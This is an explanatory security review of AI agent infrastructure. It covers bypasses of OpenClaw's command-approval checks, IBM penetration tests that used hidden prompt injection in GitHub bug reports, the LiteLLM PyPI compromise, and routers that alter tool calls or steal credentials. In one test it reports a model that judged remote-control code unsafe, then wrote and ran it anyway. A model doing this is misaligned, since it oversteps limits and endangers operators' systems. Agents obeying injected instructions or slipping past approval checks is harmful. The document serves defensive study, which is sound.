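The owner of an OpenClaw agent can let it run certain commands without asking. The software decided whether a command qualified by examining its text. But the shell, the program that carries out typed commands, later interprets that text by its own rules, which can differ from those of the check. The shell may join pieces of text that the check treated separately. A permitted program may be able to start a forbidden one. A rule may ban an option by its full name while the program also accepts a shortened form.

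OpenClaw's developers patched one flaw of each kind between February 22 and 24. Adding each new trick to a list of banned text works only until someone finds another. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that the check interpret a command as the shell would and refuse anything it cannot interpret. OpenClaw could also run approved programs directly, without a shell, but the agent would lose convenient ways of combining them.

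OpenClaw also passed its sandbox settings to Docker, the program that runs the containers, without checking whether they were safe. Anyone who could influence those settings could give a confined agent control of the host computer. The fix added nearly 700 lines of code.

### What the counts measure

These counts show where people found flaws, not how often attackers used them. OpenClaw's sudden popularity attracted researchers, and a coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories. The shares depend on where researchers choose to look. Among the 190 advisories in a February snapshot, those about the rules for approving commands were the largest group, at 24.2%. By April their share had fallen to 16.4%, although their number had risen from 46 to 77.

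The 2.3% for the context window is a poor measure of how common prompt injection is, because an advisory usually describes something a developer can fix. For example, one flaw put text from Slack into the model's standing instructions. When a model follows instructions in an ordinary email, there may be no faulty line of code to report. The attack may also use only tools and commands that the rules allow.

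A high number of public advisories can be a good sign if it means people are finding and fixing flaws. A closed product with no public advisories may have just as many flaws.

### Penetration tests of two closed products

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM, 2026) describes authorised attempts in 2025 to break into two unnamed proprietary agent products.

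The first was an assistant that helped developers fix bugs reported on GitHub. A stranger could hide instructions in a bug report so that the assistant would read them but people viewing the page would not see them. The attack began when the project's owner tagged the report for the assistant. The development team had treated the tag as consent to everything the assistant did, but the owner could not know what they were consenting to.

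The assistant also had a list of permitted commands, some of which could start other programs. The testers used those commands to run their own code on the company's servers, where they reached storage containing copies of other projects. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

The second product let users build chatbots and write tools for them. When the testers asked its model for code that would give them remote control of the server, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging screen also let users run their own code without involving the model, so a more cautious model would not have solved the problem. The container did not limit outgoing connections, and it kept data from earlier sessions that another user might have been able to read.

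Two tests can't show how common such flaws are, and access to the first product's source code sped up the testers' work. But the results show that a closed product with formal security reviews can have the same basic weaknesses as an open-source one. Eykholt and colleagues recommend sandboxes, narrow permissions, checks on inputs and outputs, and logs of what each agent does.

They also warn that protections can become too complicated to use correctly. OpenClaw has separate permission lists for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, with rules about which list takes priority. An owner can write a policy that passes an automated audit but doesn't do what the owner intended.

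### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source model gateway that companies run as a central service and developers install as a package inside other programs. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two tampered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages.

Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack to March 19, when attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and began stealing credentials from projects that used it. LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its release process. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers seem to have used a maintainer's PyPI account to upload their versions directly, bypassing that process. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so reviewing the code there would not have revealed the attack.

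Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the incident to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package in place of a private one with the same name. But the accounts from LiteLLM, PyPI and Datadog all point to stolen credentials.

The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to servers, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. Datadog reports that it also collected cryptocurrency wallets and secrets from build systems. The malware sent what it found to the attackers, installed a program that could download more malware, and tried to spread through Kubernetes. In version 1.82.7, it ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway code, but in version 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM.

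Accounts differ on how long the tampered versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and *Security Townhall Updates*, by its chief executive, Dholakia, and its technology chief, Jaff, repeats that figure. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer period fits the download count much better, because LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, which would give only 68,000 in 40 minutes. PyPI carried out the quarantine itself, which is another reason to favor its figure.

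If installations ran at their normal rate, about 46% of those in those two and a half hours fetched a tampered version. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations do not pin a version. As with postmark-mcp, the number of downloads does not show how many victims there were.

The people at risk had installed or upgraded LiteLLM without pinning its version. Some had never chosen LiteLLM, because an agent framework or MCP server installed it for them. LiteLLM's hosted service was unaffected, and so was its official Docker image, a ready-made container for running the gateway, which used pinned components. Many companies that ran LiteLLM as a central gateway were probably safe for this reason, but developers who used it inside another program may have lost their credentials.

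LiteLLM and Datadog report stolen credentials but no altered tool calls. Removing the tampered package does not make those credentials safe again, so Datadog advises replacing every credential that an affected program could access. For a central gateway, that could mean the keys for every model provider the company uses.

LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, rebuilt its release process and began signing its Docker images. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which uses short-lived publishing tokens. PyPI recommends that users set their installers to ignore any package less than three days old. This setting would have excluded both tampered versions, but it needs an exception for urgent security fixes.

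LiteLLM itself has also had flaws. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post about model gateways, describes one that LiteLLM disclosed in August. Anyone with a valid gateway key could make the gateway send the company's provider credentials to an address of their choice. LiteLLM had a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete and the software did not check settings nested inside others. Giving employees limited keys offered little protection, because even a limited key could be used to expose the provider credentials.

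### Routers that alter responses

Some people buy access to models through resellers because it is cheaper or the provider does not serve their country. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a sandboxed coding agent through each router, carried out every tool call the router returned, and watched for signs of an attack.

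Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into tool calls. The researchers also sent planted Amazon cloud credentials through the routers, and 17 of the free routers used those credentials. Another free router emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50.

The nine routers are about 2% of the sample, and the test may have missed others. One of them began attacking only after 50 requests, so a customer who tried it with ten would have seen nothing wrong. Another attacked only when the agent was running commands without approval on projects in certain programming languages. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and it left out gateways meant for large companies, so the 2% figure doesn't apply to those gateways.

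An honest router can also send its customers' traffic through a dishonest one. Users choose only the first router in the chain and cannot see the others. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected decoy routers and received other people's traffic, which included 440 Codex sessions and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval.

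*What the Middleman Delivers*, a November study by Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), screened 3,332 responses from 20 relays to harmless requests for code and setup instructions and found no altered code. Its sample was different, since it included only services with an English interface that accepted cards or PayPal. It was also small. Even if 2% of all such services altered responses, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about two thirds of the time. The requests also contained no credentials to steal and involved no long agent sessions, so they might not have triggered an attack.

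Wu and colleagues did find other problems. In the first round of tests, four relays returned tool calls even though the request had turned tools off. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. At least one charged for the extra tokens, so customers who pay by the token can end up paying for text they didn't send. None of this proves dishonesty, because a relay may have legitimate reasons to add its own instructions to a request.

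### Protections on the customer's side

Liu and colleagues tested three protections that customers can add without help from the router or the model's provider. The results in the blog post come from generated examples rather than real attacks.

The most effective defense was a rule that blocked downloads from unapproved sites and the installation of unapproved packages. It stopped all 1,000 attacks in the main test and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless commands. In a further test, every attack designed to get around the rule succeeded, for example by using an approved site.

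The second protection flagged unusual tool calls. It caught 89.0% of the plain attacks but only about half of the more evasive ones, and it wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. The third, a log of requests and responses, doesn't stop attacks, but after an incident the owner can use it to identify which sessions went through a bad router and which credentials to replace.

None of these can show whether a tool call is the one the model wrote. The researchers tested four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, and none checked for this. Altered calls reached the agents in a valid form almost every time. A sandbox or an approval prompt could still have prevented harm, but this measurement included neither.

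### Signed responses and sealed routers

Liu and colleagues propose that model providers sign each tool call, though they knew of no major provider that did. The agent's software would check the signature before running the call, so a router could not change the call unnoticed. A signature wouldn't stop a router from reading passwords in the traffic. It would also be valid on a harmful call from a hijacked model, as with the signatures on messages between agents.

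Xie and colleagues built a router called AEGIS that also keeps the traffic private and requires no changes from the provider. The part that handles plain text runs in an enclave, an isolated area of the computer that even the router's operator cannot read or alter. The customer's software verifies which code is running there before it sends anything. In tests, AEGIS blocked altered tool calls, package swaps, attacks that began after a delay, and credential theft from the traffic. It added about six milliseconds to each request.

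With AEGIS, a router's operator can still see the size and timing of messages and their token counts. The design also relies on secure hardware and on someone having reviewed the code, because the check only identifies which code is running. In a small trial, two coding agents reviewed a version with ten planted violations. One found eight and the other found all ten. A dishonest operator has no reason to install AEGIS, so it would protect people mainly if customers refused to use routers without it.

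### One gateway or many separate checks

A central gateway can make agents safer. If it holds the provider keys, a hijacked agent can't steal them. A company can set spending limits and permitted tools in one place, keep one set of logs, and cut off every agent quickly in an emergency. Without a gateway, someone has to configure each agent separately and may forget one.

Concentrating keys and messages in one gateway also makes a failure worse. A flaw can expose every key the gateway holds and every message that passes through it, and an outage can stop every agent at once. The gateway's logs may contain private files and passwords, so they need protection too.

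OpenClaw's advisories support both sides. The gateway had more flaws than any other part, but the mistake with display names recurred because each platform had its own check. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a single policy check that covers every path from a request to a command. Such a check would be easier to trust if it were small and did little else. In AEGIS, for example, the trusted code that handles the traffic is 851 lines long, and billing and account management run elsewhere.

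A reseller's router adds little security for someone with one agent and one provider, and it lets another party read all the traffic that passes through it. A company with dozens of agents has a better reason to run its own gateway, because it can give each agent a separate key with narrow permissions and a spending limit, and give the gateway only the provider keys it needs. These limits reduce the damage from one stolen key if the gateway enforces them correctly.

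The company also has to keep the gateway up to date without installing a tampered release. Pinning LiteLLM to a version from before March 24 would have kept out the malware, but that version still had the flaw disclosed in August.
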